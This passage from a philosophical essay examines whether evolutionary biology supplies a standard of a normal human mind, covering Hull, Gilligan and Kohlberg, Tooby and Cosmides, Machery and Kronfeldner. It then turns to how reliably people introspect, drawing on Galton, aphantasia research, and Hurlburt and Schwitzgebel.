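Philosophers who defer to a qualified judge usually assume that a human mind can be sound or defective. Hume compared the sound mind to a healthy eye, and Firth wanted his ideal observer to be otherwise normal. The philosopher of biology David Hull thought that evolutionary theory offers no standard for sorting minds this way. If he is right, Martin and Ruth may just be two varieties of human being, neither a better specimen than the other.

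### Hull on species

In *On Human Nature* (1986), Hull rejects the old idea that a species is a kind in the way gold is. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, no other atom does, and that number explains how gold behaves. If humanity were like gold, all human beings would share some feature that nothing else has, and philosophers could try to find it. But on Hull's view a species is a population with a history, and an animal belongs to it by descent. A tiger cub with no stripes is still a tiger because its parents were tigers, while a perfect copy of a tiger that evolved on another planet would not be one. Ruth is likewise human because of her ancestry, whatever she feels or doesn't feel about her friends.

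The members of a species also vary, and natural selection cannot work unless they do. Hull accepts that all the members of a species may at some time share a trait that no other species has, but he thinks this is rare, accidental and temporary. The traits that people propose for human beings are usually either found in other species or missing in some people. Nearly everyone has a heart, but so do fish. Only human beings speak languages like ours, but newborn babies don't, and some people never will.

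The usual reply is that these people would speak if they had developed normally. Hull objects that this reply needs an account of what makes one course of development normal. Rarity is not enough to make a trait abnormal. Fewer than 1 person in 20 in Britain has group AB blood, and nobody considers it defective. Haemophilia is also rare, but doctors call it a defect because people who have it may bleed to death. Anyone who calls Ruth's coldness abnormal likewise needs a reason beyond its rarity. Her coldness may hurt her friends, but that is a moral complaint, which they can make without a theory of species.

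Many people fear that without a common nature there would be no basis for human rights. Hull, quoted in *A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery, 2008), says that the ingenuity spent on proving that people are essentially the same would be better spent on explaining why they must be the same to have rights. This is a fair challenge, because a man who has lost the power of speech has a right not to be tortured, and we recognize that right without first deciding whether speech is essential to humanity.

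Hull's argument shows that no trait is essential to being human, but people without a shared essence could still be nearly identical. The argument also does not refute every standard for moral judgement. If Michael Smith can derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent, they will apply to Ruth whether or not there is a human nature. And while biology may give no grounds for condemning the conscience of a judge who burns heretics, it does not justify him either.

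### A scale built on boys

Another objection to a single standard is moral, because people who take one group as the norm may describe everyone else as a failed version of it. The psychologist Carol Gilligan made this complaint about Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development in *In a Different Voice* (1982).

Kohlberg told people stories such as that of Heinz, whose wife will die unless he steals a drug that he can't afford. He scored the reasons they gave for their answers, using six stages:

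1. They obey in order to avoid punishment.
2. They serve their own interests and trade favours.
3. They care about other people's feelings and expectations, and about keeping relationships good.
4. They uphold the law and the social order.
5. They appeal to basic rights and to rules that a whole society could agree on.
6. They follow universal principles that they have chosen for themselves.

Kohlberg later kept the sixth stage only as a theoretical possibility, because nobody in his long-term study had reached it. To calculate a person's overall score, a researcher multiplies each stage's number by the percentage of answers at that stage and adds the results. Someone with 60 per cent of her answers at stage 3 and 40 per cent at stage 4 scores 180 + 160, or 340.

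Kohlberg based his stages of moral development on a study that followed only boys. Gilligan argued that he had mistaken a typically male path for the human one. Many of the women she interviewed approached a moral problem by asking who would be hurt and how they could look after everyone involved. She called this an ethic of care and contrasted it with an ethic of justice, which emphasises rights and fair rules. She thought Kohlberg's scorers tended to put care at stage 3, so a woman could seem less mature than a man because her concerns were different. Gilligan did not claim that every woman reasons in one way and every man in the other.

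Suppose Martin says that Heinz should steal the drug because his wife is frightened and depends on him, while Ruth says he should steal it because the right to life outranks the right to property. A scorer might well place Ruth above Martin. Her answer may be better, but the order in which the boys in Kohlberg's study developed cannot prove it. That order shows at most that boys who give both kinds of answer give Martin's kind first. Kohlberg needed a separate argument that the later answers are better, and he offered philosophical ones.

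Gilligan claims that women get lower scores on Kohlberg's scale and that the scale leaves out something valuable. The second claim could be true even if both sexes scored the same.

### What the reviews found

Walker (1984), in *Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning*, tested the claim about scores by collecting results from 108 samples, totaling about 8,000 people. Males scored clearly higher in only eight. Girls scored higher in the five childhood samples with a credible difference. Men scored higher in all four adult samples that showed a difference, but those comparisons were often unfair. In one Indian study, for example, the men were self-employed professionals and most of the women were housewives. Studies of men and women with similar education and work generally found no difference.

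To combine the results, Walker then converted each one into a Z score, which measures how surprising it would be if the sexes were equal, added the scores, and divided the total by the square root of the number of results. The combined score was 0.73 in favour of males. Chance alone would produce a score at least that high about 23 times in 100. Walker did not calculate the average size of the difference, so we cannot know from his figure whether it was large or small.

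His method also made a difference between the sexes harder to find, because many researchers had not reported exact figures for each sex and Walker entered their results as zero. For example, four studies with a Z score of 1 each give a combined score of 4/√4, or 2, which would happen by chance about 2 times in 100. Adding twelve studies entered as zero lowers the combined score to 4/√16, or 1, which would happen about 16 times in 100. Walker acknowledged that this might distort the result, though he also pointed out that researchers who find a difference are more likely to publish it.

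The psychologist Diana Baumrind replied in 1986 that only the adult samples mattered, because Gilligan's charge concerned the highest level people reach. Girls might be ahead at twelve because they mature earlier. Baumrind also complained that Walker had counted her study as showing no difference, when she had reported that fathers scored higher than mothers. Walker had noted that her result came from only part of the data. Even if we accept her correction, most adult samples showed no significant difference.

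Gilligan's complaint seems fairer as a criticism of the early versions of the scale. When Constance Holstein rescored the same interviews by a newer method, the women's most common stage rose from 3 to 4, while the men's remained at 4. One of Kohlberg's colleagues claimed that the revised rules should stop scorers from underrating answers about love and relationships.

Equal scores would not show that the scale covers everything important. Boys and girls may do equally well on an arithmetic test, but the test does not measure how well they sing. Walker himself admitted that nobody can know whether Kohlberg would have found the same stages if he had studied girls.

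Jaffee and Hyde (2000), in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, reviewed studies of the two kinds of moral reasoning Gilligan had described, care and justice. They measured each difference by *d*, the gap between women's and men's averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Women used care reasoning more (*d* = 0.28), and men used justice reasoning more (*d* = 0.19). Jaffee and Hyde concluded that these differences did not strongly support the claim that women mainly use care reasoning and men mainly use justice reasoning.

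If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.28 means that about 61 women in 100 use more care reasoning than the average man. Someone guessing a person's sex from the score would be right about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by tossing a coin. Sex would account for about 2 per cent of the variation between individuals, and the rest would be variation within each sex.

How much men and women differ in their moral responses depends on what researchers measure. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011) combined 19 studies of how well people notice the moral side of a situation, and found an average difference of 0.25 in favour of women. *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) re-analysed 40 studies about harming one person for the sake of others, and found a larger difference. It compared people's answers when the harm would lead to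 the better outcome with their answers when it wouldn't. Women were more reluctant to do harm in either case (*d* = 0.57), but the sexes hardly differed in how much the outcome affected their answers. Even with a difference in reluctance of this size, more than a quarter of women would be less reluctant than the average man.

Not every such difference has to be a moral one. The sociologist Gertrud Nunner-Winkler discusses one of Gilligan's examples, in which a girl and a boy, both six, each want to play a different game from the one a friend wants to play. The girl proposes taking turns, whereas the boy would rather play his own game alone. Nunner-Winkler says the girl may care more about company and the boy more about the game, and that neither preference is morally better. She also asked young people whether a doctor should give a fatal dose of morphine to an incurable patient who begs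 for it. If women feel more bound to relieve suffering, they should have said yes more often, but 24 of the young women said yes, compared with 30 of the young men.

Gilligan was right that a scale built on one group needs testing on others. Kohlberg's scale needed testing on girls, and Gilligan's own account of women's development, which came from interviews with 29 women considering an abortion, needed testing on other women just as much. The evidence for separate male and female moral natures is weak. But the large variation within each sex is still a problem for a single standard, because a researcher who studied an average man and an average woman would miss most of the ways people differ.

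### Why complex mechanisms are shared

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue from genetics that people must share the same basic mental equipment, even though they differ so widely. Their argument concerns complex adaptations, which are mechanisms with many interdependent parts that natural selection built because they helped our ancestors reproduce. The eye is one, and compassion might depend on another, which would have to recognise distress, tell whether it is real, and move a person to help.

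Suppose that building such a mechanism requires ten genes, and that half the population carries each one. If people inherit the genes independently, the chance that any one person has all ten is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Everyone else would have useless pieces of the mechanism. The next table gives the proportion of people who would have a complete set for different numbers of genes.

| Share of people who carry each gene | Ten genes needed | A hundred genes needed |
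|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | practically nobody |
| 90% | 35 in 100 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 90 in 100 | 37 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 99 in 100 | 90 in 100 |

Tooby and Cosmides think that complex adaptations need hundreds or thousands of genes, so the second column is closer to what they have in mind. Such a mechanism can be common only if nearly everyone has nearly all of the genes for it.

The few people who had all ten genes could not reliably pass the mechanism on either, because sexual reproduction breaks up the combination, however useful it is. A parent with one copy of each gene has a 50% chance of passing each one to a child, so only 1 child in 1,024 would get all ten from that parent. The other children would have to get the missing genes from the other parent, who probably lacks several.

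Tooby and Cosmides argue that complex mechanisms can still evolve, because selection builds them in small steps. A gene that is slightly useful by itself spreads until almost everybody has it. A second gene that is useful only in the presence of the first can then spread too, because its carriers will nearly always have the first. By the time a mechanism has a hundred parts, the genes for the earlier ones have long been universal.

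They expect people to differ mainly in less essential ways, and suggest that parasites explain why people differ genetically as much as they do. A germ that has adapted to one person's proteins will do less well in someone with different proteins. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one made of wood, one of brick and one of stone. The families inside live the same way, but termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the other two. They also cite a finding that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local populations, and only 7 per cent between the groups that people call races. So they reject the idea that different peoples have different natures.

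Geneticists can easily miss what everyone has in common, because they measure heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. Almost everyone is born with two legs, so the heritability of leg number is about zero, even though human genes carry the instructions for two legs. Factor analysis could likewise miss a compassion that everyone shared equally.

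Sex is the one large exception to the argument. Men and women have different reproductive organs, and each set needs many genes. Tooby and Cosmides explain that both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both designs, and that a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them. In principle, such a switch could also produce two moral psychologies. The argument therefore does not justify Kohlberg's decision to study only boys, and the case against two moralities has to rest on evidence such as Jaffee and Hyde's.

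A block of genes that children inherit together would be another exception. Tooby and Cosmides say that nobody has observed a large block of genes working this way in human beings, and that they do not expect anyone to. But biologists have since found one in a wading bird, the ruff. *A supergene determines highly divergent male reproductive morphs in the ruff* (Küpper et al., 2016) reports that males come in three types. Some defend territories, some court females alongside the territorial males, and some look like females. A stretch of about 125 genes controls the difference, and the birds inherit it as a block because part of the chromosome is reversed. So the argument makes different inborn designs very unlikely in human beings, but not impossible.

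### Strength, stable mixtures and upbringing

The calculation applies only when a mechanism needs all its genes at once. Suppose everyone has the mechanism for compassion, and each of ten further genes makes it one point stronger. If half the population carries each gene, the average person has five extra points. About 89 people in 100 have between three and seven, and about 5 in 100 have two or fewer. Martin could have eight and Ruth two. The genes are as common as before, but each now works by itself, so people vary in how compassionate they are.

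Tooby and Cosmides accept differences of this kind. Their example is a mechanism for aggression that everyone has but that is easier to set off in people with a "shorter fuse". They think most inherited personality differences are accidental variation of this sort and serve no purpose. If that is true of Ruth's coldness, it may be equally true of Martin's warmth.

Selection can also keep two types in a population when each does better as it becomes rarer. In a standard example from game theory, "hawks" fight over food and "doves" retreat from a fight. Let the food be worth 4 and an injury cost 10. Two hawks fight and each wins half the time, so on average each gets (4 − 10)/2, or −3. A hawk who meets a dove takes all 4 and the dove gets nothing, while two doves share the food and get 2 each. If 40 per cent of the population are hawks, the average results are:

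- hawk: 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2
- dove: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

When hawks and doves are in balance, neither type does better, so the mixture lasts. If hawks become more common, they meet each other more often and do worse than doves, so their numbers fall back. A cold minority might persist among warm people in a similar way. Selection would then be maintaining both types, so we could not call the minority a mistake of nature, and a majority of 60 per cent would have no better claim to be the human standard. Tooby and Cosmides doubt that large sets of genes divide people into such types, but they allow that a single gene might act as a switch.

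They think circumstances are more likely to determine which mechanisms become active. The temperature of an alligator's egg determines its sex, and a child who suffers for being gentle may become aggressive through a mechanism that gentler children also have. On this view, a person can have a mechanism for sexual jealousy all his life but never feel jealous, because nothing has triggered it.

Unlike Spurzheim, who appealed to undeveloped organs, Tooby and Cosmides say what should trigger the mechanism, such as signs that a partner is unfaithful, so other people can check whether it does. But we cannot infer from the genetic argument that compassion depends on a complex mechanism. Someone has to show that separately for each supposed part of human nature.

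If it is true of conscience, the foreman who feels nothing after beating his apprentice probably has the same mechanism as Butler, with a different threshold or a different history. This would support Butler's belief that nearly everybody has a conscience, but not his trust in its verdicts. Tooby and Cosmides stress that the biological function of an adaptation is to help people or their relatives reproduce, not to make anyone happy or good. A conscience that excused cruelty to strangers might have served our ancestors' children very well. If someone's conscience condemns such cruelty, its failure to do what selection favoured doesn't show that it is mistaken.

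### Machery's field guide

Edouard Machery accepts Hull's criticism of essences but still thinks human nature is worth studying. He defines it as the properties that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. These include walking on two legs and the capacity to speak, even though some people cannot speak. The properties need not be unique to humans, so fear of sudden noises can also be included. The belief that water is wet is not part of human nature, although practically everyone holds it, because people learn it from experience and did not evolve to have it.

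Machery compares an account of human nature to a field guide to birds. The guide describes what a robin usually looks like, and one white robin does not make it wrong. Machery uses the typical sense of human nature and adds a condition about causes. His account avoids Hull's main objection because which traits are typical can change as the species evolves, and a person who lacks a typical trait is still fully human.

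The condition about causes is hard to apply to moral feelings. People may learn from their parents to feel uneasy about neglecting a sick friend, and may have evolved to learn this easily. It is then unclear whether the unease belongs to human nature or only the readiness to learn it. Machery's account also barely covers stable mixtures of types. If 60 per cent of people are doves, "most people are doves" is true, but a good field guide would also describe the hawks.

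An accurate field guide to human beings could show that Ruth is wrong about mankind, but it could not show how people should behave. An accurate entry on the cuckoo includes the chick's habit of pushing other eggs out of the nest, without implying that the habit is good. Revenge and favouritism towards relatives may well be typical of human beings because of evolution, in which case they would belong in Machery's guide just as compassion does. He does not offer the guide as a way to find out whose conscience to follow, and it could not be used for that.

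### Kronfeldner on normal and proper human beings

Maria Kronfeldner argues in *What's Left of Human Nature?* (2018) that people use the phrase "human nature" for three purposes that no single thing can serve: to say who is human, to describe what humans are typically like, and to explain why they are like that. She thinks that ancestry determines who is human, statistics describe what is typical, and inherited biological resources help explain it. All three are legitimate subjects of study, but none of them shows how a human being ought to be.

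Kronfeldner's main worry about normative uses is dehumanisation, which she defines as regarding some people as less than fully human. People easily slide from "human beings typically reason in this way" to "those who don't are not quite human". They have spoken this way about women, disabled people and the inhabitants of colonies. Grading women as immature because they do not reason like Kohlberg's boys would be a milder version of the same mistake. If ancestry alone makes someone human, nobody can be more or less human than anyone else, however untypical.

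One could object that doctors need some idea of how a human body ought to work to tell illness from harmless variation. Kronfeldner can answer that they can look at whether a condition causes pain or stops people from doing what they want. That seems enough for most cases, including haemophilia. It is less clear that it is enough for a man who feels no compassion and is content. A doctor who wants to treat him has to appeal to other people's interests or to a view about what makes a life good, and it is better to state such a view openly than to call it a fact about the species.

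Typical traits are still relevant to ethics despite her criticism. If almost everyone finds solitary confinement unbearable, a prison governor has good reason to expect that the next prisoner will too. But the typical reaction is only evidence about what will hurt that prisoner, and the governor must revise the expectation if the prisoner turns out to be an exception.

The same applies to Butler and the man who believes he must kill the cousin of his brother's murderer. Both are human by descent, both probably have whatever mechanism a conscience requires, and each may be typical of his own society. On Kronfeldner's view, neither can win the argument by calling the other unnatural. They would have to discuss whether the cousin has done anything to deserve death.

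## How accurately people report their own minds

Martin has to describe what he finds in himself correctly before he can extend it to anyone else. Butler and Hume both knew that vanity distorts such descriptions. The nineteenth-century French philosopher Auguste Comte went further and denied that a mind could observe its own thinking at all.

### Comte's objection and Mill's reply

In *The Principles of Psychology*, James (1890) quotes Comte's argument that a thinker cannot divide himself in two, with one half reasoning while the other watches. Comte says passions are a little easier to observe, but a man in a rage is in no state to study it. Someone who empties his mind to observe it will find nothing going on there. Comte adds that philosophers have looked inward for two thousand years without agreeing on one established proposition, and that inner observation gives almost as many results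 as there are people who practise it.

John Stuart Mill replied that people can observe a thought through memory just after they have it, so Ruth doesn't have to watch her guilt while she feels it. She can notice it afterwards, as someone who was reading when the clock struck can often still count the strokes. Mill also had little respect for the reformed phrenology that Comte wanted to put in place of introspection, and he pointed out that nobody can match mental powers to parts of the brain by observing only the brain. Scharff (2010), in *Mill versus Comte as Positivist Philosophers of Science*, holds that Mill misunderstood Comte's criticism of inner observation, but Mill's reply does answer the argument in the passage that James quotes.

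James accepted that the reply also lets in a new source of error, since memories can be wrong. He says that if having a feeling were enough for knowing about it, babies would be infallible psychologists. A psychologist must also name the feeling and compare it with others, and by then it has passed. Someone who says "I am angry" is in the state of saying so, which has slightly weakened the anger. James concluded that introspection is fallible in the same way as any other observation, and that the only safeguard is for later observations to correct earlier ones. He lists several things people often cannot tell by introspection, including the order of very rapid feelings, whether two feelings are exactly alike, and why they did something.

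Comte's complaint about disagreement is harder to answer. Mill showed that people can examine their own minds, but not that they will agree about what they find.

### The dispute over imageless thought

The philosophers Comte had in mind were untrained, and the first experimental psychologists hoped training would end the disagreements. *Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended* (Schwitzgebel, 2004) describes how seriously they took this training. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the leading laboratory in Leipzig, was reputed to refuse data from anyone with fewer than 10,000 laboratory introspections. His student Edward Titchener, who taught at Cornell, wrote a training manual of about 1,600 pages.

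One of Titchener's exercises shows introspective training at its best. When two notes sound together, a listener can sometimes hear a third, lower note whose frequency is the difference between the other two. Titchener had his students sound whistles of 1,584 and 1,980 vibrations a second, which should produce a third note of 396, two octaves below the lower whistle. Beginners may miss it, but the teacher knows what pitch it should have, so he can test a student who claims to hear it by playing several real notes and asking which is closest. A student who is only imagining the note will often choose wrongly.

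Psychologists had no such check when they asked whether people always think in images. Oswald Külpe and his students at Würzburg said they had found thoughts that contained no images. One of the students, Karl Marbe, asked observers to lift two weights and say which was heavier. They reported various sensations and images, but nothing that seemed to be the judgement itself. *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* recounts that both Wundt and Titchener disputed the Würzburg findings. Wundt thought that an observer could not answer a difficult question and watch himself answering it at the same time, which was close to Comte's objection. Titchener examined his own thinking and found images nearly everywhere. Even the word "meaning" came to him as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark.

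Titchener could say that the Würzburg observers had overlooked faint images and bodily sensations for lack of proper training, and they could reply that his students had learned to find sensations wherever he expected them. Both accusations were plausible, and more training could not settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed about which training was good. In 1911, Angell's *Imageless Thought* still described a considerable group of psychologists as holding that much of our thinking goes on without discernible images. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *European Responses*, some German psychologists reacted by giving up experiments on how the mind works in general and studying the values and motives of particular people. The behaviourists went further and tried to do without introspection.

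The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt thinks that later psychologists have misread the episode. In the subtitle of *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy*, a chapter in his book on sampling inner experience, he says that introspecting subjects "did agree" about imageless thought. On his reading, the observers in both places described much the same elusive experience, and the professors disagreed about what to call it. If so, the dispute is like the one in which Martin and Ruth feel the same thing at the bedside, but Ruth's theory leads her to interpret it as self-interest. Hurlburt has a reason to favour this reading, because his own subjects report thoughts without words or images and he does not want critics to dismiss those reports the way the behaviourists dismissed Külpe's.

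But perhaps both sides reported correctly, and Titchener had more mental images than the people at Würzburg. Psychologists should have considered this, given a survey published more than twenty years before the dispute.

### Galton's breakfast table

In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), Francis Galton asked people to think of their breakfast table as they had sat down to it that morning and describe the picture in their mind's eye. He asked whether the image was dim or fairly clear, whether it was as bright as the real scene, whether all the objects were well defined at once, and whether the colours of the china, toast, mustard, meat and parsley were distinct and natural. He printed replies from 100 men, at least half of them distinguished in science or other intellectual work, and compared them with replies from 172 boys at Charterhouse school.

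The men's answers varied enormously, and Galton ranked them from most to least vivid. The man in twelfth place could see his breakfast table as well in every detail as if it were in front of him. A man near the middle put the brightness of his image at between half and two-thirds of the original. The last man remembered the table but did not see it, and described his powers as "zero". The man in 89th place called his image dim and indistinct, yet he could list split herrings, broiled chickens, light-coloured marmalade and faint green plates with stiff pink flowers. He evidently remembered the details without much of a picture, so testing his memory of breakfast would not have revealed how dim his image was.

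Galton first asked scientific friends about their mental images, and most told him they had none. They had thought "the mind's eye" was a figure of speech. One wrote that he did not see a remembered scene any more than a man sees the thousand lines of Sophocles he can recite. This astonished Galton, who had assumed everybody meant such phrases literally. When he pretended to doubt people who did have images, they were just as surprised. The two groups had lived among each other for years, using the same words, without noticing the difference. In the *Mental Imagery* chapter of his later book, Galton remarks that even a strong ability to visualise may go unnoticed in ordinary social life.

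Galton also drew a bolder conclusion, that scientific men as a class have feeble powers of forming images. In *Inquiries into Human Faculty* he describes saying to people, "I want to tell you about a boat." A young lady immediately saw a large boat pushing off from the shore, full of ladies and gentlemen, with the ladies in white and blue. A man used to philosophising saw nothing definite, because he was waiting to hear whether it was a barge or a punt. Galton inferred that people who deal in abstractions suppress their images until their ability to form them weakens.

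Galton's own figures don't support his claim that scientists are deficient in mental imagery. *Scientists are not deficient in mental imagery* (Brewer and Schommer-Aikins, 2006) re-examines them and finds that at most seven of his 100 men lacked images, although perhaps 30 or 40 of the 100 were scientists. Brewer and Schommer-Aikins also sent Galton's questions to 72 professors of physics and chemistry. Of the 35 who sent usable replies, none lacked images and only 6 per cent had very weak ones. They think Galton formed his theory from a few striking early replies and then interpreted the rest of his data in light of it.

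The professors' replies refute the claim that most scientists lack images, but they cannot show that scientists are exactly like everyone else. If 1 person in 100 has no images, a group of 35 will include no such person about 70 per cent of the time. Galton also mentions men who said they could not form images and so never returned his questions, and some of the 37 professors who did not reply may have had the same reason.

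### Counting people without images

Interest in people without mental images revived after 2010, when the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues described a patient who had lost his. In 2015 Zeman named the condition aphantasia, which usually means having no voluntary visual images, or almost none. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) finds that researchers still disagree about whether the word should also cover an inability to imagine sounds and smells, and whether someone who has involuntary images qualifies.

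Most studies use the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire. It asks people to picture four scenes, such as a rising sun, and to rate four details of each from 1, "no image at all", to 5, as vivid as normal vision. Scores therefore run from 16 to 80. Wright, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities*, gave it to 3,049 people of 85 nationalities. They advertised a project on "cognitive processes" and did not mention images, so as not to attract people who already thought their own imagery unusual. They then combined their results with those of earlier surveys. How many people count as aphantasic depends heavily on the rule:

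| Rule for aphantasia | People asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One general question about imagery | 5,010 | 8.9% |
| Score of 16 to 23 | the same 5,010 | 1.5% |
| Score of 16 to 32 | 1,004 | 3.9% |
| Score of exactly 16 | 3,049 | 1.2% |
| Score of exactly 16 | 9,063 (combined) | 0.9% |

The same people answered both times, but 8.9 per cent seemed to lack images when they summed up their imagery in one answer, compared with 1.5 per cent when they pictured particular scenes. This is a reason to be cautious about introspection in general. Different kinds of imagery can also produce the same total score. Someone whose images are always vague and dim scores 32, and so does someone who has moderately clear images for half the items and none for the others.

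Wright and colleagues count only people who score exactly 16 as having aphantasia, which puts the figure at about 1 in 100. They also put 6.1 per cent of the combined sample at the other extreme, with images nearly as vivid as sight. *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* (2025), a study of college students, still gives the older range of 2 to 5 per cent for aphantasia. In *Mental Imagery*, Crump (2021) reports that all 118 students questioned at Vassar College in 1902 claimed at least some imagery, and suggests that this might cast doubt on whether anyone lacks it. The lower figure could explain this result, because if 1 person in 100 has no imagery, about three in ten groups of that size would include no such person.

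### Three tests that do not rely on reports alone

A questionnaire cannot show whether two people have different mental images or just describe the same ones differently, so psychologists have looked for bodily or perceptual effects of imagery that are hard to fake. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025) reviews the main tests.

Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson used binocular rivalry in a 2018 study. If one eye sees a green horizontal pattern and the other a red vertical one, the viewer sees one pattern for a while and then the other, rather than a mixture. The experimenters told people which pattern to imagine, then showed them both patterns, one to each eye. Most people were more likely to see the imagined pattern first, but people with aphantasia were not.

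In 2021 Marcus Wicken, Keogh and Pearson had people read frightening stories line by line in a dark room and measured how well their skin conducted electricity. Skin conductance rises when fear makes a person sweat. It rose in people who form mental images and stayed nearly flat in people who don't. Both groups reacted to frightening photographs, so the people without mental images were not just hard to frighten. Wicken also asked the subjects to summarise the stories, and discarded the results of those who could not.

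The third test measured the pupil, which narrows in bright light. Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022), in *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, showed people bright or dark shapes and then asked them to imagine the shapes while looking at a blank screen. People with ordinary imagery had smaller pupils when they imagined bright shapes than when they imagined dark ones. As a group, people with aphantasia showed no such difference. They still appeared to be trying, because their pupils widened when they had to imagine several shapes instead of one, as pupils generally do when a task takes more effort.

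### Do minds differ, or only descriptions?

These results make it very hard to hold that people with aphantasia merely describe ordinary images in an unusual way. Someone who had ordinary images but understated them would still start to sweat at the story. Phillips adds that he himself has no visual images but would report fairly vivid sounds in his "mind's ear". It would be odd if he understood the questions about sounds but misunderstood the ones about sights.

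However, there is strong evidence on the other side. People who deny having mental images do about as well as everyone else at many tasks that seem to need them. In one such task, people see drawings of two solid objects and decide whether they show the same object rotated. Most people say they rotate one of the objects in their minds, and they take longer the further it has to turn. Phillips reports that people with aphantasia show the same pattern of speed and accuracy, although those with the lowest possible score were slower.

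People without mental images might be using words instead, for example by remembering a tilted pattern as "two o'clock". In a 2022 experiment, Knight and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing a striped patch for a quarter of a second, covering it with another pattern, and asking for its tilt nine seconds later. On half the trials, subjects also had to memorise a series of dots during the wait. The people without mental images still did as well as those with them.

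Schwitzgebel has taken seriously the view that people with aphantasia have images but fail to notice them. According to a summary of the third chapter of his *Perplexities of Consciousness* (2009), more than a century of attempts to match reports of imagery with performance on tasks had largely failed. He would expect a clearer match if vivid images helped with such tasks and people reported them accurately. Matthias Michel and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people with aphantasia have unconscious images, and that they may not have bothered to form any in the pupil and rivalry tests. Phillips finds this implausible because stories prompt images without any decision to form them, and because participants' pupils showed that they were making an effort in the pupil test.

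Phillips's own explanation is that "imagery" covers at least two abilities: picturing how things look, including their colours and textures, and keeping track of where things are and how they would move, which need not involve anything like a picture. Brain injuries can damage either ability and spare the other. Phillips thinks that most people with aphantasia can't picture things but do have spatial imagery, which is enough to rotate an object in the mind, though not to make the pupils narrow. The questionnaire covers only vividness, so they truthfully choose the lowest rating and don't report their spatial imagery.

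This fits the evidence better than the alternatives, though it may not be a complete explanation. In another experiment from 2025, Chang and colleagues could tell from activity in the visual part of the brain what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, but the activity took a different form from other people's. Zeman's group asked people with the lowest possible score, who had answered "no image at all" to every question, whether they ever had brief flashes of imagery, and 30 per cent said yes.

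So minds do differ, and people's reports are fairly good evidence of that, but weaker evidence of how they differ. A person may be right that he lacks something other people have but wrong about how much he lacks. The tests also compare groups, usually small ones, so they can't be used to confirm any one person's report. Nobody has an equivalent of the pupil test for compassion. If Ruth says that she feels nothing when her friend cries, she may be right, or she may be rating a real but undramatic concern as zero because she expects compassion to feel like a lump in the throat.

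### Inner speech and the beeper

Some adults report little inner speech, although many people assume that everyone talks silently to themselves all day. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, a 2024 study by Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan, compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a great deal. Those with little were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging from pictures whether the names of two objects rhymed, as "sock" and "clock" do. They were no worse at switching between tasks, which psychologists had thought people manage by prompting themselves in words. The reports therefore matched some, but not all, of the differences in performance that a theory of inner speech would predict. The study could not show whether having little inner speech caused the difficulty with rhymes, or whether people who are poor at handling the sounds of words tend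 to have less inner speech.

Nedergaard and Lupyan relied on people's general descriptions of their inner speech. Hurlburt distrusts such descriptions, so he gives people a beeper that sounds at about six random moments in an ordinary day. At each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it, and within a day he interviews them about those moments. He tries not to suggest what they should have found, and expects them to get better at describing their experience over several days.

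In 2008 Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey published results from 30 students. Inner speech occurred in about a quarter of the moments sampled, but some students had none and others had it most of the time. About a fifth of the moments contained what Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking, a definite thought with no words or images, much like what Külpe's students had described. Hurlburt also says that people's general beliefs about themselves are often badly wrong. Someone who is certain that he always thinks in words may find hardly any when the beeper sounds.

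### Schwitzgebel's distrust and Hurlburt's reply

Schwitzgebel goes further and says that people are highly unreliable even when reporting their current experience. He asks people how much of what they see at one moment is clear. Many say that most of the scene is, apart from the edges. Then they fix their eyes straight ahead while somebody slowly brings in a playing card from the side, and they are surprised at how close to the centre it must come before they can tell its suit.

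Schwitzgebel has also compared how students in different generations described their dreams. In 1942 about 71 per cent of a group of American students said they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When he put the same questions to students in 2001, only about 18 per cent said so. Black-and-white films may have made people's dreams less colourful. It seems at least as likely that the films gave people a comparison to use when describing their dreams, and that many in one generation or the other described them wrongly.

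Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel debate the matter in their 2007 book, *Describing Inner Experience?*, for which they interviewed a young woman they call Melanie about moments when her beeper had sounded. Hurlburt agrees with much of Schwitzgebel's case, including that people answer badly when asked what their vision or dreams are generally like, because they consult a theory instead of an experience. But he argues that "What was in your experience at the moment of the beep?" is a narrower question, and that careful interviewing can help a person separate what she noticed from what she assumes must have been there. Schwitzgebel replies that the interviews might themselves shape Melanie's answers, and that she might still be filling gaps in her memory with her theories. He has little confidence in the details of her reports.

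Hurlburt seems right that the narrower question is better. The fall from 8.9 to 1.5 per cent in the counts of aphantasia supports this, though the questions there were still about imagined scenes. But a better method can still be inaccurate. Hurlburt has no way to check whether Melanie really had the thought she describes, whereas Titchener could calculate what tone a student should hear from two whistles. Schwitzgebel also thinks that the study of the mind cannot do without introspection, and that psychologists should cautiously revive training like Titchener's.

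### Reports of what caused an action

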